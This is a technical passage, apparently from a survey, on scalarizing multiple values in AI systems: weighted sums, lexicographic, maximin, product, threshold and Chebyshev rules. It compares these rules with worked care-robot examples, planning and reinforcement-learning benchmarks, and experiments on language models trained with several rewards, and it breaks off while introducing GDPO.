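A weighted sum needs an exchange rate between any two values, and some philosophers deny that there always is one. Raz imagines a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, develops this reasoning as the small-improvement argument.

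No weighted sum can reproduce this pattern. If a nurse judges that neither B nor C is better, a weighted sum can match that judgment only by scoring them equally, which it does when the weight on compliance is about 0.706. But if C's compliance score then rises from 0.75 to 0.76, the sum ranks C above B, while the nurse may still think that neither is better.

Philosophers disagree about what the argument establishes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes several positions. Some hold that one career is better, or that they are exactly equal, and that people can't tell which. Broome and others think it can be indeterminate whether one career is better, just as it can be indeterminate whether someone is bald. Chang argues that the options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. The disagreement matters to a designer because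 further study may reveal the right weights if people merely lack information, but no amount of questioning will find an exact exchange rate if there isn't one.

One way to represent such judgments is to use a range of weights and call one option better than another only if it scores higher under every weight in the range. Suppose the weight on compliance can be anything from 0.55 to 0.75. B scores higher than C at 0.55 and lower at 0.75, so neither is better, and this is still true after the small improvement to C. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) explores objectives of this general kind for AI systems, either as rankings that leave some pairs unranked or as probabilities over several rankings.

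Such a ranking may have no best option. Sen proposes that a choice is justified if no other option is better. In the care robot's case, C beats A when the weight is 0.55 and beats B when it is 0.75, so neither A nor B is better than C at every weight in the range. The robot may therefore choose C, even though no single weight ranks C first. It may also choose A or B, so the designer still needs a way to decide among the three.

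The main danger is that a series of permissible steps could leave the patient worse off. From B, the robot could switch to a slightly poorer version of C with scores of (0.74, 0.4), and from there to a slightly poorer version of B with scores of (0.5, 0.95). Each switch is permissible under the range of weights, but after both, the patient has lost some autonomy and gained nothing. Broome answers that someone who gives up B for C has also rejected everything worse than B, and would have to disown that choice to switch to the poorer version of B. A machine could follow this advice only if it kept a record of the options it had rejected.

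The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses what Griffin calls trumping, where any amount of one value, however small, is worth more than any amount of another. The options have a clear order, but no finite exchange rate between the two values describes it.

### Five other rules

Designers who give up weighted sums of raw scores have several other rules to choose from:

- Under a lexicographic ordering, the option with more of the most important value wins, and the next value counts only between options that tie, as the second letter of a word does in a dictionary.
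- With a threshold followed by maximization, the designer sets a minimum for one value and picks the option with the highest score on another value among those that reach it.
- Under maximin, the option with the highest lowest score wins.
- Under the product rule, the designer multiplies the scores and the highest product wins.
- Under the Chebyshev rule, the designer takes the best available score on each value as the ideal and measures how far each option falls short of it. The winner is the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest.

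The robot's plans have (compliance, autonomy) scores of (1.0, 0) for A, (0.5, 1.0) for B and (0.75, 0.4) for C. If the designer stretches the compliance scores, which run from 0.5 to 1 across these plans, to run from 0 to 1, the pairs become (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.4). The last column of the next table shows the effect of this change.

| Rule | Choice on the raw scores | Choice with compliance rescaled |
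|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic, autonomy first | B | B |
| Lexicographic, compliance first | A | A |
| Autonomy of at least 0.4, then most compliance | C | C |
| Maximin | B | C |
| Product | B | C |
| Chebyshev with equal weights | B | C |

On the raw scores, B ranks first under all three rules. The lowest scores of A, B and C are 0, 0.5 and 0.4, the products are 0, 0.5 and 0.3, and the largest shortfalls are 1, 0.5 and 0.6. After the rescaling, B has a compliance score of zero and C ranks first under all three. The lowest scores become 0, 0 and 0.4, the products 0, 0 and 0.2, and the largest shortfalls 1, 1 and 0.6. A designer who replaces the sum with one of these rules therefore still has to choose scales.

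The three rules depend on different features of a scale. Multiplying all compliance scores by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves the order unchanged, so the product rule doesn't depend on units. It does depend on the zero point, which is why it moved to C when half the doses began to count as zero. A weighted sum depends on units but not on the zero point. The same is true of the Chebyshev rule, because moving the zero point shifts the ideal along with the scores without changing the shortfalls, while changing a unit does change them. Maximin depends on both the unit and the zero point.

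### What each rule costs

Maximin ranks plans only by their lowest score. A plan that scores (0.51, 0.51) on compliance and autonomy ranks above one that scores (0.50, 1.0), so the patient loses almost half their autonomy for a gain of 0.01 in compliance. Plans that score (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.0) tie, although the second is better on autonomy and equal on compliance, so the designer needs a tie-breaking rule. Maximin can also direct most of the resources to a value that is slow to improve. If a point of compliance takes nine hours and a point of autonomy takes one, maximin assigns nine of the robot's ten hours to compliance.

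The product rule is less extreme than a weighted sum because the rate at which it trades one value for the other changes with the scores. At any option, one unit of compliance is worth a/c units of autonomy, where a and c are the autonomy and compliance scores. That is 2 units at B but only about 0.5 at C, so the scarcer autonomy gets, the more compliance it takes to make up for losing a unit of it. The designer can make one value more important than the other by raising the scores to different powers. With constant returns and powers of 0.51 for compliance and 0.49 for autonomy, the robot spends 5.1 of its 10 hours on compliance and 4.9 on autonomy. Under a weighted sum with the same weights, it spends all 10 on compliance.

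When all scores are positive, the product rule ranks options in the same order as the sum of their scores' logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. A designer can therefore use the rule for outcomes without leaving Harsanyi's framework, provided that logarithms are the right utilities. However, an option that scores zero on any value gets a total of zero, whatever its other merits. Negative scores can produce absurd results, since two negative numbers have a positive product.

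If the designer instead multiplies expected utilities, the rule conflicts with expected utility theory and can lead a planner to abandon its own plan. Epstein and Segal give an example with two people, one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health adds 10 to a person's utility, one unit of money adds 2, and two units add 3 in total. The best plan under this rule is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Each person then expects a utility of 7, for a product of 49. After the toss, keeping to the plan gives a product of 12 × 2 = 24, while giving all the money to the loser gives 10 × 3 = 30. A planner who recalculates therefore abandons the plan, unless the new calculation accounts for the even chance the loser had of getting the health.

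Unlike a weighted sum, the Chebyshev rule can select options in a dent. For example, C wins on the raw scores whenever the weight on the compliance shortfall is between 1.2 and 4 times the weight on the autonomy shortfall. The rule can select any Pareto-optimal option if the designer places the ideal slightly above the best scores and sets each weight to 1 divided by the option's shortfall on that value. The option's weighted shortfalls then all equal 1, so a rival could beat it only by being better on every value, which is impossible if the option is Pareto-optimal.

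However, the ideal depends on the option set. Suppose the compliance shortfall counts double and the robot can choose only between B and C. The best compliance score is 0.75, and the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 for B and 0.6 for C, so the robot chooses B. If the robot can also choose A, the best compliance score rises to 1. B's largest weighted shortfall rises to 1.0 while C's stays at 0.6, so the robot chooses C, even though the only change was adding an option it doesn't choose. The designer can prevent such reversals by fixing the ideal in advance. Like maximin, the rule also ignores all but the worst shortfall, so an option can tie with one that dominates it.

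A threshold is easy to explain and doesn't require an exchange rate, but someone has to choose the level, and small differences around it have large effects. With a minimum autonomy score of 0.4, a plan with scores of (0.76, 0.40) beats one with (0.75, 0.90), and a plan with an autonomy score of 0.39 is ruled out however much treatment it secures. Strong optimization pushes the protected value down to the minimum whenever that raises the other value. If the robot has 1,000 hours and must spend at least 4 on autonomy, it spends 4 on autonomy and 996 on compliance. A small error in measuring autonomy can then leave the patient below the minimum.

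The designer must also decide what happens when no option reaches the threshold. In Skalse and Abate's version, the system then maximizes the protected value. They also describe a rule for several thresholds, which picks the option that reaches the most of them. With minimums of 0.7 for compliance and 0.3 for autonomy, this rule picks C, which reaches both, over A and B, which reach one each.

### Strict priority and very large weights

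A lexicographic ordering suits a designer who thinks that no amount of one value can make up for any loss of another. Units and zero points don't affect it, because it uses only the order of the scores on each value. But the system will give up all of the lower value for any gain in the higher one. With autonomy first, a plan with scores of (0, 1.0) beats one with (1.0, 0.99), and the patient gets no treatment in exchange for one hundredth of a point of autonomy. With safety first, the self-driving car from the earlier example stays parked. As the option set grows, exact ties on the higher value become rarer, so the lower value may stop affecting the choice.

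On a finite set of options, a weighted sum with a large enough weight imitates a lexicographic ordering. Suppose autonomy scores come in steps of 0.1 and compliance scores range from 0.5 to 1.0. For autonomy to take strict priority, its smallest step must outweigh the whole range of compliance:

w2·0.1 > w1·0.5

The weight on autonomy must therefore be more than 5 times the weight on compliance. With steps of 0.01 it must be more than 50 times as large, and with steps of 0.001 more than 500 times.

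If autonomy can take any value between 0 and 1, no ratio is large enough, and no formula of any kind can express the ordering as a single number. Debreu proved this, and Vamplew and colleagues cite his result against Silver and colleagues. Each level of autonomy would need its own stretch of numbers to rank the compliance scores at that level, and no two stretches could overlap. Every stretch contains at least one fraction, but there are more levels of autonomy than there are fractions, so the stretches can't all fit.

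Computers store scores with a limited number of digits, so the steps never become infinitely small. But a standard 64-bit number holds only about 16 significant digits, and if the ratio of the weights is much larger than that allows, rounding erases the lower value from the total. The required ratio also grows with the range of the lower value. If the lower value is profit, and its range grows from 0.5 in a small test to 1,000 in a wider search, the ratio needed for autonomy steps of 0.1 rises from 5 to 10,000. A weight that gave autonomy strict priority in the test can therefore let profit override it in the wider search.

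## Simulations: planning, learning agents and the choice of norms

A researcher who already knows a problem's frontier can run a rule at many weights and see which compromises it finds. Frommann did this with the two invented frontiers from the opening section, one bulging outward and one dented inward. Each frontier trades off two costs that range from 0 to 1. He marked 10,001 points along each curve and tried four rules at 99 settings each.

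On the dented frontier, the weighted sum gave only the two endpoints. It produced the highest possible level of the first cost when that cost's weight was below 0.5, and the highest level of the second when the weight was above 0.5. The Chebyshev rule, which here minimizes the larger of the two weighted costs, moved gradually along the same curve as the weight changed. For weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on the first cost, Frommann's formula gives first costs of 0.67, 0.56 and 0.45.

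The weighted sum also tended to select the ends of the frontier that bulges outward, although every point there is selected under some weights. By the curve's equation, points between the ends are selected only when the weight on the first cost is between 0.25 and about 0.73. The other 52 of the 99 weight settings select an end, where one cost is at its worst. Even moderately lopsided weights select an end because the curve's slope is finite at both ends.

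Frommann's version of the product rule turns each cost c into a score of 1 − c², raises each score to a power that serves as its weight, and multiplies the two results. At either end of a frontier one score is zero, so the rule never chose an end. On both frontiers its choices clustered around the point where the two costs are equal, which makes the rule inconvenient for a designer who wants an option with very unequal costs.

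Under the fourth rule, the designer names a target compromise and writes instructions in words, such as "if both costs are tolerable, the result is desirable", where a cost is more tolerable the closer it is to the target. With this instruction, the choices followed the target along almost the whole dented frontier. When Frommann changed "desirable" to "tolerable", every choice moved to the same end of the frontier. When he instead added an instruction that a result is undesirable if either cost is undesirable, the choices gathered near the balanced point wherever the target was. The rule avoids numerical weights, but it is very sensitive to wording.

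### Paths around obstacles

Robots that plan a route often have to trade off the length of the path against its distance from obstacles. Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2024), in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems Using Weighted Maximization*, compared weighted sums with the Chebyshev rule on such problems. In the simplest problem, a robot can pass between two obstacles or go around them. The weighted sum found several paths through the gap but very few around the outside. They point out that trying more closely spaced weights would not help, because the missing paths lie in a dent.

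For each problem, Wilde and colleagues drew 200 random sets of weights and counted the clearly different solutions each rule produced. They also measured the largest gap, meaning the greatest distance from any point on the frontier to the nearest solution found.

| Problem | Solutions, weighted sum | Solutions, Chebyshev | Largest gap, weighted sum | Largest gap, Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
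| Two obstacles | 9 | 17 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Car on a three-lane road | 22 | 29 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Network of paths, total closeness to obstacles | 11 | 40 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Network of paths, closest approach only | 6 | 10 | 0.42 | 0.20 |

A third measure shows a smaller difference. It estimates what share of all possible score combinations the solutions match or beat, and for the car it rises only from 0.95 to 0.97. The weighted sum therefore captured the overall shape of that frontier well but left holes in it. The holes matter if somebody wants a path in one of them, but the simulations didn't involve users, so they don't show whether anyone would.

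The Chebyshev rule is also harder to compute on a network of paths. Suppose a robot can reach a junction by two routes, with costs for length and risk of (1, 5) and (4, 4), and the rest of the trip adds (5, 0). The totals are:

| Route | Sum at the junction | Sum at the goal | Larger cost at the junction | Larger cost at the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Second | 8 | 13 | 4 | 9 |

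Under the sum, the first route is better at the junction and stays better, so the planner can discard the second. A planner using the Chebyshev rule has to keep both, because the second route is better at the junction but worse in the end. The number of routes to keep can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and Wilde and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.

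The computation time was manageable in practice. On networks of 2,000 points, a planner that kept at most 50 routes to each point found nearly optimal paths in under three seconds, although this was about 250 times as long as the standard method for sums took. Adding an estimate of the remaining distance cut the time to under half a second. But the designer still has to find suitable weights for the Chebyshev rule, which Wilde and colleagues leave as an open problem.

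### Deep Sea Treasure and a simulated city

In the examples so far, the planner is given the effect of every action. A learning agent has to discover these effects by trial and error. An old test for such agents is Deep Sea Treasure, a small grid game that Vamplew and others used in 2011 to compare learning algorithms. The agent's task is to collect as much treasure as possible from the sea floor in as little time as possible.

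A simplified version with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose three treasures are worth 1, 20 and 100 and take 1, 10 and 20 steps to reach. If each step subtracts c from the total, the totals are 1 − c, 20 − 10c and 100 − 20c. The nearest treasure beats the middle one whenever c is above about 2.1, and the farthest beats it whenever c is below 8. At least one of these conditions always holds, so the agent never goes for the middle treasure. As c rises past about 5.2, the agent switches from the farthest treasure straight to the nearest.

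Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) propose a new way to train agents on weighted sums in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They acknowledge that in Deep Sea Treasure it would recover only the extremes of the dented frontier, as would any method that uses weighted sums. Their improvements to training don't change which points on the frontier the weights can select.

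Tasks like this are useful because the researcher can list all the good options and know that one is missing from the results. When a large system doesn't find a compromise, it is often unclear whether the compromise doesn't exist, can't win under any weights, or was too hard for the training to find. The results on these tasks prove that weighted sums can miss good compromises, but they don't show how often real problems have dents, because the designers built the dents into the tasks deliberately.

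*GraphAllocBench* contains a more demanding set of tasks, also with deliberately shaped frontiers. An agent assigns a simulated city's limited resources, such as water, food and labour, to various needs. It receives the weights as input, so one trained agent can serve people with different priorities. The benchmark compares four training methods by the volume of score combinations that the agent's solutions match or beat, as a share of the best possible volume.

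The four methods scored between 0.89 and 1.00 on the easiest problem, which has a smooth frontier that bulges outward. They scored between 0.07 and 0.28 on a dented problem with two objectives, and between 0.01 and 0.30 on a dented problem with five. A method that used a smoothed version of the Chebyshev rule scored highest on both dented problems. That rule handles dents better than a weighted sum does, but the method still left more than two thirds of the volume uncovered.

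Dents may not be the main reason for these low scores. Both problems also have sparse rewards. One objective, for example, gives no reward until the city produces more than five units of something. Agents often produced too little, which used up resources without earning any reward. The results also varied a lot between training runs. The 0.28 is an average over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

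*GraphAllocBench* also measures whether raising the weight on an objective increases the reward for it. On this scale, 1 means the rewards always rise with the weights and 0.5 means there is no relation. On the dented problem with two objectives, all four methods scored above 0.9, so raising a weight usually increased the matching reward, even though the agents stayed far from the frontier. On another problem, the method with the largest volume scored only 0.65, so a designer who raised the weight on a neglected value couldn't rely on getting more of it.

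### Choosing norms for a society

An optimizer can also choose among sets of norms, as in the work of Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues. The result of strong optimization then depends on how the values of the norms in a set add up.

Suppose a care home can enforce only three norms for its robots, and each norm scores the full weight of the value it supports: 0.4 for safety, 0.35 for autonomy and 0.25 for privacy. At first the staff have three proposals: robots must report missed doses (safety), patients may refuse a dose (autonomy), and bedrooms may not have cameras (privacy). The home adopts all three, for a total of 1.0. A program then searches for more norms and finds two that support safety. Robots must alert a nurse after every refusal, and they must lock the medicine cabinet at night. The three safety norms score 1.2, so the home drops the right to refuse and the ban on cameras, although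 its weights haven't changed.

The cause is the constant return to each further norm, as in the example of the robot's 10 hours. One solution is to count each value once, however many norms support it. The mixed set then scores 1.0 and the three safety norms score 0.4, but a second safety norm is worth nothing even if the home needs it. If each further norm for the same value instead earns half as much as the one before, the scores are:

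| Norms adopted | Full weight each time | Each value once | Half as much each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three for safety | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Two for safety, one for autonomy | 1.15 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| One for each value | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A society also has to decide whose weights to use. Suppose the home wants a single policy for giving medicine. Five groups of residents and relatives would put weights of 0.55, 0.55, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9 on compliance, with the rest on autonomy. One family of rules picks the shared weight w that minimizes the sum of |w − wi|^p, where wi is group i's preferred weight. With p = 1, the rule minimizes total disagreement and gives the median, 0.6. With p = 2, it gives the average, 0.64. As p grows, the largest disagreement counts for more, and w approaches 0.725, halfway between the two most extreme groups.

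A designer might prefer a large p because it protects the group that is worst off. But plan A overtakes plan B at a weight of two thirds, so at 0.6 or 0.64 the robots accept refusals, and at 0.725 they give every dose whatever the patient wants, which is the first choice of only one group. The rule produces a compromise between the weights, but the weighted sum turns it into an extreme policy. Plan C, the compromise between the policies, can't win at any weight.

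### Soft maximin and a change of units

Designers of alternative rules face similar problems with scales. *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, a 2021 workshop paper by Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, tests four rules that weigh losses more heavily than gains and compares them with a threshold rule. Three of the four each apply a single curve to every reward and then add the results. One turns a reward x into ln(x + 1) if x is a gain and into 1 − exp(−x) if x is a loss (a negative number). Large losses therefore count for much more than gains of the same size, so the system tries to avoid doing very badly on any objective.

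In one of their four small grid worlds, an agent has to get past a box. It can quickly push the box into a corner, where the box gets stuck for good, or take a few more steps to move it reversibly. The agent gets one reward for finishing the task and another for safety. Smith and colleagues multiplied one of the rewards by factors from 0.01 to 100 to see how each rule performed. The table shows average scores during training for three of the five rules.

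| Change to the rewards | Log-exponential curve | Purely exponential curve | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1 | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Task reward × 100 | 10.9 | −1.7 | 9.9 |
| Safety reward × 100 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 10.7 |
| Safety reward × 0.1 | −14.4 | −14.9 | −15.2 |

All five rules did badly when the safety reward shrank to a tenth. The formula for losses suggests one reason. It turns a loss of 1 into about −1.7 and a loss of 0.01 into about −0.01. The curve is almost a straight line for small losses, so the rule behaves much like a weighted sum. A loss of 100 becomes about −3 × 10^43, which outweighs everything else, so a loss-averse curve protects a value only if the designer has chosen the right units for it.

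Smith and colleagues found no clear winner across the four worlds, though the log-exponential curve did well more often than the others. After training, that curve and the threshold rule performed almost equally. None of the five rules is a plain weighted sum, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of them is better than a weighted sum. The score used to rank them is a weighted sum in which a unit of safety counts as much as 10 to 50 units of task performance, depending on the world.

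### A threshold that leads to a worse plan

A threshold rule can even choose a dominated option. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) shows this with a trader who delivers a shipment to another planet and returns with the payment. On each leg, the trader can take a slow, safe route, a faster route with pirates, or a teleporter that is instant but fails 15 percent of the time. The aim is to finish as quickly as possible while keeping the chance of success above 88 percent.

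There are nine plans. These five matter here:

| Way out | Way back | Chance of success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleporter | Teleporter | 72% | 0 |
| Teleporter | Safe | 85% | 8.5 |
| Pirates | Safe | 90% | 14.5 |
| Safe | Pirates | 90% | 19.9 |
| Safe | Safe | 100% | 22 |

The best plan is to take the pirate route out and the safe route back. But a standard learning agent decides separately at each planet, using the average results it expects from there. For the return trip, the pirate route is faster and has a 90 percent chance of success, which is above the 88 percent threshold, so the agent plans to take it. Only the safe route out then keeps the overall chance above the threshold. The agent's plan is exactly as likely to succeed as the best one but takes 5.4 units longer.

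The agent has taken its allowed risk on the wrong leg. Facing the pirates on the way back saves only 2.1 units of time compared with the fully safe plan, while facing them on the way out saves 7.5. The agent can't tell this from the second planet, because the choice there depends on what it could have done on the first leg. Remembering the rewards so far doesn't help, since the reward for success is zero after every successful trip out.

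A weighted sum with positive weights avoids this mistake, because it never ranks a dominated plan first, but it doesn't find the best plan either. If a successful delivery is worth less than about 67 units of time, the trader teleports both ways. Between 67 and 90, the trader teleports out and returns by the safe route, and above 90 the trader takes the safe route both ways. The best plan, which risks pirates on the way out, lies in a dent in the Pareto front, so no choice of weights ranks it first.

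Vamplew and colleagues suggest several remedies. A method that evaluates whole plans would find the right one, and here it would have only nine to compare. Some learning algorithms adjust the whole policy at once and so avoid the problem of separate decisions. The trader could also toss a weighted coin before each trip, as in the earlier examples of lotteries, but the results would then vary more from trip to trip.

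### Curved rules in training

Ambadkar and colleagues tried four ways of adding a non-linear formula to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, and all four made training unstable or lost the intended advantage. PPO improves an agent in small steps. The version they used removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20 percent in one round of updates. Ambadkar and colleagues argue that this limit suits a signal with fixed weights, but becomes too loose or too tight when a non-linear formula keeps changing the weights during training.

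One of the formulas came from the product rule. It weights each objective in inverse proportion to its margin above the worst possible level, so neglected objectives get more weight. Suppose an objective's true margin is 0.10 but the agent, early in training, estimates it as 0.05. The weight is then 20 instead of 10. The same error at a margin of 1 would change the weight by about 5 percent. The rule is therefore most sensitive to estimation errors for the objectives it is meant to protect. Capping the weights made training more stable, but an objective at the cap no longer gained weight as its margin shrank, and that gain had been the rule's appeal.

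Another formula approximated a maximum over the objectives, and a setting controlled how sharply it concentrated on one of them. High settings made training unstable, and low settings made the formula almost linear. Ambadkar and colleagues found no setting in between that worked across their environments.

They describe these failures without reporting scores, so their severity is hard to judge. In *GraphAllocBench*, agents also learned with PPO and a curved formula, the smoothed Chebyshev rule, and reached a perfect score on the easiest problem. That formula combined the rewards before training, whereas Ambadkar and colleagues put theirs inside the calculation of each update. The failures may therefore come more from where the algorithm applies the curve than from the curve itself.

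Ambadkar and colleagues also found that part of the poor performance of weighted sums comes from training. If two rewards pull an agent in opposite directions, adding them first cancels much of the information about each one. In their tests, this cancellation removed 60 to 65 percent of the learning signal. Their method processes each reward separately and applies the weights at the end. It still uses a weighted sum, but it found better sets of compromises than earlier methods on tasks with up to nine objectives.

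### Well-tuned fixed weights

The strongest practical evidence for weighted sums comes from multi-task learning. Researchers have developed many algorithms that adjust the weights during training or modify the updates when tasks conflict. In experiments presented in 2022, several of these more complex methods showed no advantage over fixed weights.

In the main experiments, a model learned to translate English into French and one other language, either Chinese, German or Romanian. The researchers used a small model so that the languages would compete for its capacity, which would give the special algorithms more conflict to resolve. To set the weights, they used nine different shares of French examples, from 10 to 90 percent, and combined each with six learning rates, which control the size of the training steps, for a total of 54 models per language pair. For Romanian and French, the models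 with fixed weights translated clearly better than those trained with the special algorithms. Tests on images of overlapping digits and street scenes also showed no benefit from the special algorithms.

With a poorly tuned learning rate, a whole series of models with different weights could do worse on both languages than a well-tuned series. The street-scene experiments, which took 1,960 models, searched learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.01, and the best results all came from rates between 0.0001 and 0.001. A new algorithm can therefore look better than a weighted sum only because its developers tuned it more carefully.

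The true frontier for these models is unknown, unlike in Deep Sea Treasure, so comparing the methods won't reveal a compromise that they all miss. The translation, digit and street-scene experiments also involve only two tasks at a time. In the linear models that Hu and colleagues analysed, two tasks never produce a dent in the frontier, because reversing the sign of one prediction removes any negative correlation between them. Their theory would therefore predict good results with two tasks, and such results don't show whether fixed weights would still find the balanced models when three or more tasks compete for a model's capacity.

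## Experiments with language models trained on several rewards

A language model can give many answers to the same question, and these answers are its option set. To train it on several rewards, a developer has it write a group of answers to each question, scores every answer on every reward and adds up the weighted scores. The training algorithm then makes answers with above-average totals more likely and the rest less likely. Some rewards come from short programs that check a final result or count words, and others from reward models that imitate people's judgments. A developer can also use the rewards without changing the model. As the model writes, it generates several possible continuations, and a program picks one with a high weighted total.

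Nobody knows the frontier of a language model, so when one reward falls, researchers have to work out whether the loss came from maximizing the weighted sum or from the training method. They can compare two models to help tell which. If the second model scores higher on every reward, its weighted sum is higher under any positive weights, so the first model's training fell short. If the first model has the higher weighted sum despite its loss on one reward, its training followed the weights.

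### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang derived a formula for how one reward can fall while the total rises. It starts from the ideal training step described earlier, which multiplies the probability p of each answer by exp(η·U) and then rescales the probabilities. Here U is the answer's total and η is the size of the step. If η is small, exp(η·U) is about 1 + η·U, and the rescaling divides by about 1 + η·Ū, where Ū is the model's current average total. The new probability of an answer is therefore about

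p·[1 + η·(U − Ū)]

To get the new average of a reward r, we multiply each answer's score by its new probability and add up the results. Subtracting the old average leaves

change in average r ≈ η·Cov(r, U)

The covariance Cov(r, U) has the same sign as the correlation between the reward and the total, so a small step raises a reward only if the two are positively correlated. With many questions, the change in the reward depends on the average of the covariances within each question. The approximation omits terms in η² and higher, so it describes one small step and can't predict where training ends.

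For a weighted sum of two rewards, the covariance of the first reward with the total is

w1·Var(r1) + w2·Cov(r1, r2)

The variance in the first term is never negative, so this term can only raise the reward. But it raises it very little if the model's answers all score about the same, as when nearly all answers to a hard question are wrong. A modest conflict with the second reward can then make the whole expression negative.

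Lu and Jiang illustrate the law with a model that gives only two answers to a question. One is good and the other bad by the standard of one particular reward, here accuracy. With invented scores and equal weights, the answers might look like this:

| Answer | Accuracy | Conciseness | Clarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| Short wrong guess | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

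If p is now the probability of the guess, the covariance between accuracy and the total is

p·(1 − p)·(1 − 0)·(0.57 − 0.67) = −0.1·p·(1 − p)

This is negative as long as the model sometimes gives each answer, so every step lowers accuracy. With η = 1, each step adds 0.1 to the log odds of guessing. A model that starts out guessing 20 percent of the time will guess 40 percent of the time after 10 steps, 83 percent after 30 and 97 percent after 50.

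Accuracy falls slowly at first if the model rarely guesses. A model that guesses 1 percent of the time loses only 0.001 of accuracy in the first step, but after 46 steps it guesses 50 percent of the time. Raising the weight on accuracy from one third to 0.40, and splitting the rest equally among the other rewards, gives the full solution the higher weighted sum. Training then moves the model towards full solutions, and conciseness falls to 0.2.

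### Accuracy given up for brevity

Lu and Jiang tested nine established ways of combining rewards on small open models. Five combine the scores, including the plain weighted sum and a smoothed Chebyshev rule. The other four combine the parameter changes that each reward would make. In the main experiments, the models solved mathematics problems from the MATH-500 collection and received rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity.

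On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, eight of the nine methods made answers shorter and clearer but lost accuracy. The ninth failed to learn. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a newer model of similar size, only the weighted sum lost accuracy, which fell 0.20 from its peak as the answers shrank to about 210 tokens (words or pieces of words). Seven methods improved all three rewards, and the method that had failed to learn on the older model failed again.

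The result on Qwen3 looks bad for the weighted sum, but it comes from a single run per method. Lu and Jiang also repeated the experiment with a training algorithm that limits the size of each update. The weighted sum didn't sacrifice accuracy on Qwen3 there either, though it still did in most runs on the Qwen2.5 models. The choice of model therefore mattered more than the choice of formula, including at larger sizes. Among five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell from its peak on all but the Qwen3 model.

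Reinforcement training can be unstable even with one reward, so Lu and Jiang also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each reward alone. When accuracy was the only reward, it fell 0.059 from its peak and ended at 0.535. With all three rewards weighted equally, it fell 0.141 from its peak and ended at 0.359. Most of the larger drop therefore comes from the other two rewards. Training on conciseness alone reduced accuracy to zero.

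Two other tasks came closer to a corner solution. When a model was trained on a weighted sum of rewards to write programs, the programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19, and the share that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424. In a summarization task, the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Their faithfulness rose, since such short summaries have little room for false statements, but their coverage of the article fell from 0.241 to 0.054.

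The covariance law explains some of these losses. In an instruction-following test, the covariance between helpfulness and the total was negative for 42 percent of the prompts. Helpfulness fell by 0.04, while the reward for obeying the instructions' constraints rose by 0.19. But on MATH-500, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36 even though its covariance with the total was negative for almost no prompts.

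Lu and Jiang reply that the law describes only a single step. This reply is incomplete, because a run consists of many steps, and accuracy couldn't fall if each one raised it. Real training must depart from the ideal step somewhere. One possibility is that an update made for one question also changes the answers to others. Lu and Jiang's own second explanation is that training can stall near answers that favour the easy rewards if the model rarely produces the best answer at the start. That could account for the difference between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, but their theorem only gives conditions under which training makes steady progress.

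### A controller for the weights

Lu and Jiang also built a controller that adjusts the weights during training. It keeps a running average of each reward's covariance with the training signal and raises the reward's weight whenever this average is below a target. It never lowers a weight. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base and MATH-500, different targets for accuracy gave these averages over three runs:

| Target | Final accuracy | Fall from peak |
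|---|---|---|
| None (plain weighted sum) | 0.358 | 0.149 |
| 0.15 | 0.351 | 0.165 |
| 0.20 | 0.389 | 0.128 |
| 0.30 | 0.383 | 0.117 |
| 0.40 | 0.435 | 0.101 |

The highest target reduced the fall by about a third. However, the covariance never reached that target, so the controller raised the weight on accuracy at every step, until that weight made up 74 percent of the total. The benefit may come mainly from the growing weight on accuracy, and less from measuring the covariance.

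However, conciseness ended lower under the controller, at 0.859 compared with 0.959 under the plain weighted sum. Accuracy and conciseness add up to 1.32 under the plain weighted sum and 1.29 under the controller, and clarity improved about equally under both. By the developer's original equal weights, the model trained with the plain weighted sum is therefore at least as good, even though it lost more accuracy. This suggests that much of the accuracy loss resulted from the weights themselves.

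The smoothed Chebyshev rule can select compromises in a dent, but it didn't solve the problem either. In a single run, its final accuracy was slightly higher than the controller's (0.44 against 0.42), but its answers were three to four times as long.

On GSM8K, a set of easier mathematics problems, accuracy and clarity rose together, and the weighted sum did about as well as the controller, with an accuracy of 0.848 compared with 0.830 and slightly lower conciseness. The controller worked best where a reward declined gradually, which gave it time to react, but it didn't stop the summaries from shrinking to almost nothing.

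### Different answers, identical signals

Many developers now use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each answer only with the other answers to the same question. It adds up an answer's rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The resulting training signal determines how much more or less likely the answer becomes. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *GDPO* that adding up the rewards first erases information.

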